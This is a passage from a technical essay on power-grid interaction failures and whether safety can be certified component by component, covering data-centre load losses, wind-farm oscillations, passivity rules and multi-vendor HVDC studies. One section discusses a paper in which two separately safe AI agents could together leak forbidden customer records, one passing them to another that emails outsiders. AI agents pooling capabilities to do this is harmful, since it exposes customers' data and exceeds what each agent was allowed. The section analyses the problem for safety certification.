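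This comes closer to a pure interaction failure than anything in the earlier blackouts. The line's relays and reclosing equipment worked as their owners intended. So did the counting logic, which still suited the computers it protected, and the data centres kept running. It was a near miss, since nobody lost power against their will, but NERC was concerned that the same response from a larger group of data centres could cause serious trouble.

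### A larger repeat in 2026

A larger group did respond two years later, on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service and about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. PJM, which operates the grid in a region that includes Virginia, called it the largest such event in its history. Demand across the region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious damage.

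This time a common-mode response set off a second wave of disconnections. Preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, put the first loss at 2,970 MW. That drop in power flow raised the voltage enough to make a further 1,099 MW disconnect. The two figures add up to more than the total, so at least one of them will probably change. The second wave resembles the overvoltage loop in Spain, except that here it was customers who disconnected.

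Engineers disagree about what was wrong with the data centres' behaviour. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that they were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, disputes that reading of the 2024 event in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine. Savalia argues that "no individual setting was wrong" and that the problem was a lack of coordination with the utility's settings. Companies had copied the same reference designs from campus to campus, so their buildings tripped together.

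Savalia's explanation fits 2024 well, because most of the lasting loss came at the third dip, from buildings that had got through the first two without disconnecting for good. Bernabeu's fits 2026 better, because almost 3,000 MW appears to have disconnected after a single fault, before a counter could have reached three. The two explanations also suggest different repairs. If the problem is sensitivity, each data centre should tolerate deeper or longer dips, which an engineer can test one building at a time. If the problem is coordination, somebody has to compare the building's logic with the reclosing schedule of the lines that feed it.

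### NERC's action on large loads

When NERC reviewed the 2024 event, its reliability standards did not apply to data centres, and it left open whether they should. In September 2025 it asked utilities how they handled large loads, and found that most lacked adequate procedures for computing facilities. It followed up with a stronger alert on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that sudden reductions and large oscillations in customers' load were developing within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

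The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions, several of which directly address the Virginia problem. It says planners should obtain the data centres' protection and UPS settings, including the conditions for reconnecting, and use them to work out how much demand one ordinary fault could remove. A change in settings or use should trigger a new review. Converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training centre would count, because the building could then behave differently on the grid. The alert also calls for fault recorders and for tests with the computers installed and running.

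Utilities had to report what they had done, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the advice. FERC therefore ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by December 31. It issued the order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), six days before the July event. In August NERC (2026) released drafts for comment, including one on protection coordination and disturbance monitoring. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the standards had passed their final ballot and would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

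The first set of standards will not set the depth or length of dip that a data centre must ride through. PJM expects NERC to add those limits in 2027. Texas's own ride-through rules took effect on August 1, 2026. Until similar rules apply elsewhere, the main defence is for planners to know how data centres will respond to a dip.

Large AI training centres can also produce a common-mode response with no fault on the grid. Tens of thousands of chips work through the same phase of a calculation and finish together. *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* (Behr, 2026), citing a NERC white paper, reports that demand at one site can then drop by 300 MW in moments and return just as abruptly. Unless they are smoothed, repeated swings could push nearby generators into oscillation and damage their shafts. Nvidia, which makes many of the chips, says its newer systems have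 features that smooth out the swings.

### Three controllers that each work

An oscillation does not need a rhythmic push from outside. Controllers can create one themselves, by responding to the effects of their own corrections.

In an invented example, the voltage on a small network is 10 volts too high. A controller measures the error and corrects 0.8 of it, which leaves 2 volts, and in each later round it corrects 0.8 of what remains. If several identical controllers are connected to the same point, they all measure the same error at the same time, and each corrects 0.8 of it. N controllers together correct 0.8N of the error, so each round multiplies the error by (1 − 0.8N). That factor is 0.2 for one controller, −0.6 for two and −1.4 for three. A negative factor means that the correction overshoots and the voltage ends up on the other side of its target.

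| Round | Error with one controller (volts) | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | −6 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −2.2 | −27.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 38.4 |

If the test is whether the error shrinks, each controller passes alone and every pair passes, but the three together fail. The error shrinks only if the factor is between −1 and 1, which requires N to be below 2.5.

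Testing larger groups would not guarantee that still larger ones are stable. If each controller corrects a fraction k of the error, the group is stable as long as N is below 2/k. With a k of 0.21, every group of up to nine controllers passes and a group of ten fails. For any group size a laboratory can test, there is a value of k at which that group is stable but a group with one more controller is not. Engineers can rule this out with mathematical conditions on the controllers and the network, but not by testing small groups alone.

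Someone who looks beyond pass or fail can see a warning in the test results. One controller reduces the error to below 1% of its original size in three rounds, while a pair needs ten. The pair is stable, but its slow, swinging recovery shows that it has lost much of its stability margin.

Unlike the 50.2 Hz problem, this one does not go away when the devices differ. If the three controllers have fractions of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the total is still 2.4 and the factor is still −1.4. A smaller total or better timing helps. If the original three act one after another with the same settings, each measuring the voltage afresh, the first leaves an error of 2 volts, the second 0.4 and the third 0.08.

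Real controllers sit at different points on the network, act at different speeds and run out of capacity, so the error cannot grow forever, but it often grows until something trips or breaks. The network is also part of the control loop, so a controller that has been stable for years can become unstable when a line is disconnected.

### Texas, October 22, 2009

That happened in south Texas to two wind farms with about 300 turbines and a combined capacity of 485 MW. NERC's *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011) is the official account. *Sub-Synchronous Grid Conditions* (Gross, 2010), a conference paper by a relay engineer, adds a timeline to the hundredth of a second.

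The wind farms were near a long line with series capacitors. A long line's inductance (its tendency to oppose changes in current) limits how much power it can carry. Capacitors placed in the line cancel part of that effect, so the line behaves as if it were shorter. Utilities have used them widely for this since 1950. The drawback is that an inductance combined with a capacitance has a natural frequency, at which current can swing back and forth between them. In this line the capacitors cancelled half the inductive effect at 60 hertz. The inductive effect is proportional to frequency and the capacitive effect is inversely proportional to it, so for the line alone they balance at 60 × √0.5, or about 42 hertz. The inductance of transformers and generators lowers that figure. NERC gives a range of 10 to 50 hertz for such circuits.

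An oscillation at this frequency normally dies away because electrical resistance removes some of its energy in every cycle. But the electronic controls in these turbines responded to the oscillation by adding energy, an effect engineers call negative resistance. If the negative resistance is larger than the network's ordinary resistance, the oscillation grows. This exchange of energy between a controller and the network, at a frequency below the grid's normal one, is called subsynchronous control interaction.

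At 06:04:44.92 a fallen wire caused a short circuit on another line in the area. Relays disconnected that line in 0.05 seconds, as they should. The wind farms were then connected to the grid only through an 80-mile line with series capacitors. The oscillation built up so quickly that it damaged turbines within about 200 milliseconds, when the voltage had passed 150% of normal. The voltage kept rising to nearly 200%. About 1.5 seconds after the relays disconnected the faulty line, equipment bypassed the capacitors and the oscillation died away.

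Existing relays were little use for detecting the condition. Gross played a recording of the event through a conventional overcurrent relay with a sensitive setting. Some of its elements responded briefly and reset, and one did not respond. Relays of this kind filter out signals far from 60 hertz because these are usually noise. The companies involved asked several manufacturers for a relay that could detect the condition, and the manufacturers said none existed.

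Gross describes a new detection method that engineers built by reprogramming an existing relay. It was ready by January 2010, and the utility installed it at two sites that May. On a recording of the real event, the relay sent a trip signal after 170 milliseconds. Gross had estimated that a relay would need to send that signal within about 100 milliseconds, and the longer delay leaves almost no time for a breaker to open before the damage begins. The relay was therefore only a backup, and the main repair had to be in the turbines' controls or in the network.

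Engineers already knew that series capacitors could cause trouble for nearby generators. In 1970 and 1971 a similar resonance had damaged the shaft of a conventional generator at the Mohave power station in Nevada. But wind developers' models did not usually cover these frequencies, and some utilities left the necessary studies to the generator's owner. An owner could test a turbine thoroughly and still miss the problem, because it appeared only when turbines with this type of control were connected to this line while the other line was out of service. NERC recommended that planners look for such combinations whenever anyone adds a generator near series capacitors, or capacitors near a generator.

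### Hornsea, August 9, 2019

Ten years later, unstable control at a British wind farm contributed to a power cut that affected far more people. At 4:52 p.m. on August 9, 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London, and relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. The output of Hornsea One, a new wind farm off the Yorkshire coast, almost immediately dropped from 799 to 62 MW. National Grid ESO, which balanced Britain's grid at the time, published these figures in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

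The lightning caused a voltage dip, and the wind farm supplied reactive power to support the voltage, as it was supposed to. But its control system did not damp the response enough, so reactive power began to swing back and forth, and turbines shut down to protect themselves from excessive current. The official review by Britain's Energy Emergencies Executive Committee described an instability between the wind farm's onshore controls and the individual turbines at sea. Ørsted, which operated the wind farm, updated the turbines' software afterwards.

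Hornsea is a weaker example of an interaction failure than the Texas case because the wind farm did not meet its own specification. Grid rules required it to stay connected through a fault like this. Its owner later agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund run by the energy regulator, Ofgem. But as in Texas, two layers of control acted on the same voltage and made the disturbance worse.

Losing the wind farm's 737 MW would not have caused a power cut by itself, because National Grid ESO was holding about 1,000 MW in reserve. But the Little Barford gas plant lost its steam turbine, which had been producing 244 MW, at almost the same time. About 500 MW of small generators on local networks also disconnected, mostly in a common-mode response. These generators had relays to detect when a local network was cut off from the main grid, and one sign of this is a rapid change in frequency. The sudden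 loss of the larger plants caused a rapid change in frequency across the country, so the relays tripped about 350 MW of generation although the local networks were still connected. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers.

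## Can safety be certified one component at a time?

Component certification means approving a device or model based on tests of it alone. Ordinary tests of single devices would have missed the dangers in Texas, Virginia and Germany, but they are still a main condition for connecting equipment to a grid. One theorem shows that safe components can form an unsafe whole, while others show that components meeting a certain local condition always form a stable one. These results are compatible because they concern different properties.

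### What the tests establish

In a type test, a laboratory tests one sample, and the approval covers every unit of the same model. ENTSO-E's *Grid forming capability of power park modules* (2025) describes tests for grid-forming inverters, which hold their own voltage steady and let the current adjust, much as a conventional generator does. The tester abruptly changes the size or phase (the timing of the wave) of the voltage at the inverter's terminals and measures the current. After a change in size, the current must reach 90% of its expected value in less than 10 milliseconds. After a change in phase, the expected change in current, as a fraction of the rated current, is roughly

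Δi = (sin(δ + γ) − sin δ) / x

Here γ is the phase jump, δ is the phase difference across the inverter before the jump, and x is the inverter's effective impedance. If δ is zero and x is 0.35, a jump of 5° (0.087 radians) gives a current of 0.087 / 0.35, or about a quarter of the rated current. ENTSO-E would accept half that, partly because the response starts to fade before the instruments finish measuring it. Europe is moving to make grid-forming capability compulsory for new storage above 1 MW, according to ESS News' *Europe moves to mandate grid-forming capability for new storage over 1 MW*.

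Relay tests are simpler. A technician isolates the relay from the line, feeds it currents and voltages from a test set, and notes when it operates. If the threshold and delay match the settings on file, the relay passes. Periodic maintenance checks, the main defence against hidden failures, repeat this test and also cover the parts around the relay, such as the battery, the wiring and the breaker.

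Tests like these can show that a device would act at its setting. They would have caught some of the badly set generators in Spain, and a good enough test might have revealed the poor damping at Hornsea.

### What the tests leave out

A test bench normally replaces the grid with an ideal source, whose voltage does not respond to the device under test. The formula above has no term for the grid. If the tester cannot apply the jump at the terminals, ENTSO-E adds one number to x for the impedance between the terminals and the point where the jump is applied. On a real grid, the inverter's current changes the voltage at its own terminals and at those of its neighbours, and the neighbours' responses change these voltages again. The south Texas oscillation grew through this kind of feedback loop.

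Testing a component under conditions closer to those of the real grid helps. Under *Public Guidance on ESCR values and voltage control tuning* (2025), from the Finnish transmission grid operator Fingrid, plants in Finland tune their voltage control using a figure for the impedance of the surrounding network. Fingrid added an analysis of instability driven by converters (inverters and similar electronics) only in May 2025. In *Impedance-Based Method for Predictive Stability Assessment*, Schräder, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) argue that measuring a plant's impedance across many frequencies gives an earlier and more specific basis for judging such instability than conventional compliance tests.

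The specification may also be wrong for the system. A test compares a device with its specification, so a perfect result is no evidence that the specification suits the grid. Devices that followed Germany's 50.2 Hz rule or Spain's fixed power factor would have passed. Writing the system's needs into the specification does not always help. Fingrid's *Grid energy storage systems* requires that a storage system "does not cause any adverse impacts to the other installations". The rule is sensible, but nobody can verify it by testing the battery alone.

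Testing devices together soon becomes impractical as their number grows. If n devices can each be on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty devices have about a million, which would take two years to test at one minute each, and thirty devices would take about 2,000 years. These counts leave out differences in settings, network position and the order in which devices act. Many combinations are practically equivalent, so engineers don't need to test them all, but they need some reason to believe that the ones they skip are safe.

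Finally, a component's surroundings change after it is approved, as they did for the relays at Beck before the 1965 blackout. Whole-system analysis has the same weakness. *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates* (2026) points out that established methods cover one network configuration, one set of devices and one operating point at a time, and that engineers must repeat them after any change.

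### The case that safety does not compose

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that checking AI agents separately can miss unsafe combinations. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records, another can email outsiders, and leaking the records is forbidden. Neither agent can leak the records alone, but the first can pass them to the second, which can email them out.

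Spera represents this as a rule that a and b together produce f. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything obtainable by applying such rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Then:

- cl({a}) = {a}, which is safe
- cl({b}) = {b}, which is safe
- cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}, which is unsafe

This counterexample proves that combining safe sets does not always give a safe set. It depends on a rule that needs more than one capability together. If every rule needed only one capability, anything the pair of agents could reach would already be within reach of one of them, and checking them separately would be enough.

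The model assumes that somebody knows all the capabilities, the rules and the forbidden results, that agents share everything they have, and that using a capability does not use it up. It also treats every reachable result as reached, so it leaves out whether the agents would try, how likely they would be to succeed, and whether a monitor might stop them.

Spera acknowledges some of the limits. The mathematics was already familiar from logic, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless-looking permissions. To show that such rules are common, Spera analysed 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier ones jointly. These were ordinary dependencies, such as a travel agent needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, rather than dangerous combinations, and Spera does not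 connect them to any real incident. The same team processed both benchmarks and relied partly on an automatic rule to find the dependencies.

Spera's claim that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design" is too strong. In the example, a certifier could prevent this leak by refusing to approve any agent that can email outsiders. More generally, a certifier can choose one safe set of capabilities and approve only agents whose capabilities all lie inside it. Any team's combined capabilities then also lie inside it, so the team is safe, because Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. The drawback is that even agents that never work near the records may not email outsiders.

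Spera's remedy is to pool the team's capabilities and check them jointly. For a known team, this takes little computation, because the time needed to compute a closure is roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. The check doesn't have to cover all 2ⁿ combinations, since every sub-team of a safe team is also safe. Grids are different because removing a device can make a grid less safe, as the loss of a single line did in Texas. A study of the complete grid therefore does not cover the grid with something missing.

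Spera also proposes listing every minimal dangerous combination in advance, and claims that deciding whether a given combination belongs on the list is computationally intractable in general. That appears to be a mistake, because one closure computation for the combination, plus one for each version with a single capability removed, is enough to decide this. The obstacle is the size of the list, which can grow exponentially.

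### Limiting the gain around a loop

A list of permitted capabilities is a simple compositional certificate. Such a certificate is a property checked on each component that, under stated conditions, guarantees a property of the whole system. Control engineers have used more elaborate certificates for decades.

The small-gain condition applies to two systems connected in a loop, such as an inverter and the network it feeds. A system's gain is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input, with size measured over the whole duration of the signal. If both systems are stable alone and have gains g₁ and g₂, the loop is stable when

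g₁ × g₂ < 1

Suppose the gains are 0.5 and 1.6, so their product is 0.8. A disturbance of 10 units returns as at most 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, and the total can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. If the second gain is 2.4, the product is 1.2 and the bound grows with each trip around the loop, from 10 to 12 to 14.4. The loop might still be stable, because a returning signal can arrive with the opposite sign and cancel part of the original. The small-gain condition assumes the worst timing, so any loop that meets it is guaranteed to be stable, but a loop that fails it may be stable or unstable.

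A grid operator could turn this into a component test by promising to keep the network's gain below 2 and approving only devices with a gain of at most 0.5. A laboratory could then certify a device without a model of the grid, but the operator would have to keep the network's gain below 2 as lines opened and other devices connected.

Baros, Bernstein and Hatziargyriou (2020), in *A Framework for Distributed and Compositional Stability Analysis of Power Grids*, apply a related condition to many components at once. Each generator must settle faster by itself than its neighbours can disturb it:

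σᵢ > sum over neighbours j of cᵢⱼ

Here σᵢ is the rate at which generator i's slowest disturbance would die away if the generator were isolated, and cᵢⱼ is how strongly neighbour j influences it. If every generator meets the condition, the whole grid is stable. Baros and colleagues tried the condition on a simulated grid with three generators.

| Generator | Own settling rate (σ) | Total influence of neighbours, local control only | Total influence, with neighbours' data |
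|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 545.71 | 20.52 |
| 2 | 24 | 372.58 | 20.46 |
| 3 | 25 | 547.21 | 20.59 |

With controllers that used only local measurements, every generator failed by a wide margin. All three passed once each controller received live data from its neighbours and used it to cancel most of their influence. The certificate therefore no longer holds if the communication links fail. The condition can also be very cautious. Failing it by a factor of 25 showed only that this method could not certify the grid, which may still have been stable.

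### Passivity

Passivity limits energy instead of size. A device is passive if, starting from rest, it never gives back more energy than it has taken in:

∫₀ᵗ v(τ) i(τ) dτ ≥ 0 for every time t

Here v is the voltage across the device and i is the current into it. A resistor is passive because it only absorbs energy. Generators and batteries are meant to supply energy, so engineers apply the definition to small deviations from their normal operation. A battery delivering 100 MW can still be passive in this sense, as long as it doesn't feed energy into an oscillation around that level.

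A stable linear device is passive if and only if its conductance G(f), the part of its response that absorbs energy, is not negative at any frequency f. Connecting devices in parallel adds their conductances, so if none of them is negative, the total isn't either. Any number of passive devices therefore form a passive whole, and an oscillation dies away if something in its path absorbs energy.

Suppose a local network resonates at 30 Hz, where its lines and loads have a total conductance of 0.35 siemens. Connecting an inverter with a conductance of −0.3 at that frequency reduces the total to 0.05, so an oscillation still dies away, though slowly. Adding a second identical inverter brings the total to −0.25, and the oscillation grows. Testing one inverter on an accurate model of this network would have shown a stable result. A passivity test would have rejected the inverter before anyone connected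 it, because its conductance is negative. If each inverter had a conductance of 0.01 instead, the total would stay positive however many were connected.

This is why regulators have become interested in passivity. *Passivity Shaping over Frequency Bands* (De Luca and Jane-Soneira, 2026) reports that a non-passive offshore converter connection triggered an instability on the German transmission grid in August 2024, and that the German regulator then recommended making passivity a condition of connection for all new equipment. The regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, called for a rapid revision of Europe's connection rules when it announced its assessment in *Go-ahead for additional system stability measures* (2025).

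Inverters of the usual type cannot be passive at every frequency, so existing proposals cover only limited frequency bands. The table combines the list in De Luca and Jane-Soneira with the exact band from *Grid forming capability of power park modules*. UNIFI is an American research consortium on grid-forming inverters.

| Body | Frequencies (Hz) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fingrid | 0–47 and 53–250 | Required for grid-forming batteries |
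| NERC | 0–300 | Recommended for grid-forming inverters |
| UNIFI | 0–300, combined with low gain | Recommended for grid-forming inverters |
| ENTSO-E | 100 to a limit between 1,000 and 2,500 | Recommended for grid-forming plants |

An inverter could meet Fingrid's rule and still feed an oscillation at 400 Hz, a frequency at which ENTSO-E recommends passivity. Even within the band a rule covers, the guarantee is only partial, because the simple argument about adding conductances holds only if every device on the network is passive there, including those installed before the rule.

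Increasing passivity in one frequency band can also reduce it in another. De Luca and Jane-Soneira wrote an algorithm that adjusts a controller's gains to raise its lowest conductance in a chosen band. For one simulated converter, it raised the lowest conductance above about 80 Hz from −0.395 to almost zero, mainly by halving one gain in the part that tracks the grid's phase. In a small simulated grid with three converters, it raised the lowest conductance between about 5.6 and 8 Hz by 24% but reduced passivity at lower frequencies.

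### Certificates for realistic grids

Recent work tries to loosen these conditions without losing the guarantee. *Decentralised Plug-and-Play Stability Conditions for AC Grids* (Hallinan and Lestas, 2026) allows different conditions in different frequency ranges. The method in *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices* (Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2026) can certify some devices that are not passive in part of the frequency range. It needs only measurements of how a device responds at each frequency, so a manufacturer can keep its control software secret. An approved device can connect at any point of a network of any layout, as long as the ratio of resistance to reactance (the opposition caused by inductance) in the lines stays within a specified range. That would answer much of the objection about changing surroundings, because opening a line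 changes the layout but not necessarily that ratio.

Other certificates depend on how heavily people use the grid. Bačić, Niehues and colleagues (2026), in *A graph-theoretic view on the small-signal stability of inverter-based power grids*, compare local conditions with an exact criterion that requires data on the whole network. In their simplest case, two identical inverters share one line, and each lowers its voltage as it supplies more reactive power. The strength of that response, k, must satisfy

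k < cos θ / (2Bv² (1 − cos θ))

Here B is the strength of the line, v is the voltage, and θ is the phase difference between the line's ends, which grows as the line carries more power. If B and v are both 1, the limit on k is about 32 when θ is 10° and about 3.2 when θ is 30°. Setting k to 10 is therefore stable on a lightly loaded line but unstable on a heavily loaded one. *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) also includes line loading and reactive power flow in its local condition.

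For the two inverters, the local condition gives the exact limit. On test grids with 9, 30 and 118 nodes, Bačić and colleagues found that local conditions allowed only weaker responses than the exact criterion did, and the gap was especially wide on the larger grids. A local condition ignores some of the ways the rest of the network steadies a device, so it rules out settings that would have been safe. The analysis assumes lines without resistance, phase differences below 90° and some grid-forming capability wherever the model places a device.

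### Learned controllers with a built-in guarantee

Training normally rewards a controller for performing well on examples, which doesn't guarantee that it will be stable in other situations. Researchers can avoid this problem by restricting training to controllers that already meet a stability condition.

Srivastava, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and Cortés (2022), in *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia*, trained a controller for a simulated grid whose inertia kept changing, as it does when generators and inverters connect and disconnect. They computed near-ideal responses for 50 scenarios and fitted one controller to imitate them. Switching between stable systems can produce an unstable one, so stability at each of the ten inertia levels would not have been enough. They required a single energy-like quantity to keep falling at every level, which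 guarantees stability for any sequence of changes. The controller is a fixed linear formula, and the proof applies to a linear model of the grid.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version in which each point on the grid communicates only with its direct neighbours. It needed 90% less communication and kept the stability guarantee, but in the three cases they tabulated, the total frequency deviation was roughly four to seven times as large. Since both versions were stable by design, the larger deviation comes from using less information rather than from the guarantee.

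Neural networks can work the same way. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) proves stability for a class of controllers, then uses reinforcement learning to choose a monotone neural network (one in which a larger input never produces a smaller output) within that class. The basic theorem guarantees only that the frequency eventually settles, so the training objective includes a separate measure of speed. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) adds neural controllers to a simpler design that already keeps the network stable as devices connect. In simulations of a small direct-current grid, the neural controllers improved the voltage's response to disturbances. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies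 a stability constraint to neural networks that learn by imitation.

### When a local check is enough

Whether it is enough to check each component separately depends first on the property being checked. It is enough for non-negative conductances, whose sum is also non-negative, and for agents limited to a permitted list of capabilities, since pooling those capabilities adds nothing outside the list. But an agent that cannot leak the records alone may be able to with another agent's help. Similarly, checking a relay alone is not enough if it protects its own line without regard to where the power goes next.

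The guarantee also holds only while somebody keeps the line ratios, loading or number of devices within the range that the proof assumes. Most of the stability proofs above also apply only to small disturbances, during which an inverter behaves like its model. They do not cover an inverter that has reached its current limit or a relay that disconnects a power station. A passivity rule might have kept the Texas turbines from feeding their oscillation, but it would not have stopped the overload trips of 2011 or the overvoltage trips of 2025.

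Certifying components one at a time usually requires each one to act more cautiously than it would need to on its own. The three voltage controllers that failed together would have been safe if each had been limited to correcting at most 19% of the error per round, a limit that works for networks of up to ten such controllers. A laboratory could check that limit on one controller. But under it, a controller working alone would need 22 rounds to bring the error below 1% of its original size, while the original design needed three. A rule that allowed for larger networks would have to make each controller slower still.

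Choosing such a rule takes knowledge of the whole system, even if checking that a device follows it does not. Germany's later rule, which has inverters reduce their output gradually, is about as easy to test on one device as the 50.2 Hz rule was. It is safer because engineers had worked out what would happen if every inverter followed it.

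## How do grid operators study interactions, and how well do the studies work?

Where no rule for single components guarantees a safe grid, engineers have to study the actual devices together. In a system-level interaction study, they analyze or simulate many components at once, either before or after connecting them. These studies find problems that no test of one device would show. But since 2016 they have failed to predict a series of large power losses in North America, partly because the simulated plants did not behave like the real ones.

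### The steps of a study

Engineers first choose an area of the grid and a list of contingencies, which are the faults and equipment losses they will simulate. They usually start with the loss of each piece of equipment on its own, as the N-1 rule requires, and add combinations that worry them, such as a fault on one line while another is out for maintenance.

Grid operators then collect a model of each device. Manufacturers usually supply a "black box", a compiled file that calculates how the device would respond but hides its control software.

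Simulating every pair of devices in detail would take too long, so operators next screen for risky pairs. They can do this by comparing impedances across frequencies and looking for the combination that damaged the turbines in Texas, where the reactances cancel and the total resistance is negative. Suppose that at 35 hertz a network has an inductive reactance of 12 ohms and a resistance of 2 ohms, and that a converter has a capacitive reactance of 12 ohms, which cancels the network's. If the converter's resistance is 1 ohm, the total resistance is 3 ohms and the pair passes. If it is −3 ohms, the total is −1 ohm and the pair needs detailed simulation.

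Engineers must repeat the comparison for each state of the network. Losing a line usually raises the network's inductance, so the reactances cancel at a lower frequency, where the converter may have a different resistance. Like most compositional certificates, the method covers only small disturbances.

Screening for interactions is more reliable than using intuition to predict them. On a conventional grid, engineers can often guess which devices will interact by comparing how quickly each one reacts. Beerten, D'Arco and Suul (2016) point out that this is harder in direct-current networks, where converters store little energy and respond very fast. Interactions between these converters depend heavily on their control settings.

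Engineers then run risky combinations through electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation. Ordinary planning software tracks only the size and timing of the 60-hertz wave, so it can take a step every few milliseconds. EMT software calculates the wave itself, typically in steps of 50 microseconds or less. Simulating ten seconds of grid activity therefore takes at least 200,000 steps, compared with 2,400 for planning software at four steps per cycle. EMT simulation shows fast oscillations and brief voltage spikes that the simpler software averages away. Engineers normally simulate each device alone first, so they can tell what changes when they add the others.

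A model may still leave out something that the real controller does. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the actual control cabinet to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The cabinet receives the voltages and currents it would measure on site, and the computer feeds the cabinet's commands back into the simulation. A cheaper variant runs the manufacturer's control code inside the simulation. *Virtual control and protection system in real time software in the loop* (2026), a conference paper on converter interactions, describes both as established methods.

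If a test shows an oscillation or an unwanted trip, someone changes a setting and the engineers repeat the affected tests in case the change caused a new problem elsewhere.

### Three manufacturers in one network

High-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links carry power over long distances, often under the sea. A converter station at each end changes alternating current into direct current or back. If one company builds both stations, it can tune them to each other. Best Paths, a European research project that ran from 2014 to 2018, studied what happens when competing companies build them. Its partners were three manufacturers, three grid operators and two academic groups. *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* (Despouys, Burgos and colleagues) describes the project as the first systematic investigation of the question.

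The partners wrote a common specification for a single converter station. Each manufacturer designed a station to meet it and delivered a black-box model, which only the grid operators and academics could run. They put each model through 39 tests by itself, and the models passed 74 to 87% of them. The failures occurred largely because the specification covered a much wider range of grids than a real project would. The team therefore limited the joint tests to requirements that all three models could meet.

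For the joint tests, the team drew up five layouts, from a simple two-station link to a five-station network. They varied the cables, the control modes, the strength of the surrounding grids and the position of each manufacturer's station. The simplest layout alone produced more than 200 variations. The team picked the more realistic variations and ran about 1,100 simulations of start-ups, changes in power, voltage dips and short circuits.

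The team counted a problem as an interoperability issue only if the same scenario worked with each manufacturer's converters alone but went worse when converters from different manufacturers were combined. This criterion is close to the definition of an interaction failure because it rules out equipment that fails by itself. About 165 simulations, or 15%, had such an issue.

In one of the easiest possible cases, two 1,000 MW stations from different manufacturers, each connected to a strong grid, exchanged power through 300 km of underground cable, and the power oscillated. Yet some complicated networks with four or five stations worked well. Despouys and colleagues found this surprising, and it makes choosing which cases to simulate harder. One source of trouble was the "smart controls" that a manufacturer builds into all its stations. They work smoothly when every station has them but can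 behave unexpectedly alongside a competitor's equipment.

The project showed that such failures occur in detailed models of commercial equipment. Nobody had previously reported one for this type of converter. The 15% is not an estimate of how many real links would fail, because the team deliberately varied the conditions and many of the failed simulations may have had the same cause.

The problems were harder to fix than to find. The team could not show one manufacturer's data to another without consent, so fixes that needed both companies tended to stall, and few problems were solved. Patents also kept the team from testing some features. The grid operators and academics guessed at some of the causes and used those guesses to improve the specification for the hardware tests.

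Two of the three manufacturers then withdrew, and only one delivered a control cabinet. The team kept the hardware stage going by borrowing replicas of an existing link's control cabinets and adding a third station from the remaining manufacturer. This setup was less ambitious than a network built by three companies, but closer to what European grid operators were planning to build.

Progress since then has been slow. ENTSO-E's *Standardized control interface for HVDC SIL/HIL conformity tests* (2020) defines a common way to connect manufacturers' controls to test systems. In 2025 CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, published a proposal to let more people inspect and modify the upper levels of HVDC control software. These levels determine most of a station's effect on the grid and usually contain fewer trade secrets than the code closer to the hardware.

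By 2026, laboratories had combined different manufacturers' models in two EMT programs without numerical conflicts, according to *Testing models and physical CP replicas prior to interaction studies* (2026). But they were still struggling to test real control cabinets from more than one manufacturer together. A real-time simulator must finish calculating each time step before the next begins, and the laboratories had not yet solved the resulting timing problems.

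### What North American rules require

The Best Paths partners took part voluntarily. In North America, two NERC standards make some checks on interactions compulsory.

NERC's *PRC-012-2* requires reviews of remedial action schemes (RAS). According to FERC's summary of the standard, the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, must complete a review of each new or functionally modified scheme before it enters service. A planning coordinator must then evaluate the scheme at least once every five full calendar years to determine whether it still handles the conditions it was designed for and "avoids adverse interactions with other RAS, and protection and control systems".

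Neither of the schemes that operated in the 2011 blackout had been evaluated this way. NERC had proposed a five-year assessment long before the blackout, but left the regional bodies to write the procedures. Henneberg and Erwin recall in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC called the early standards "fill in the blank" and did not make them enforceable. FERC approved the present version in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), six years after the blackout.

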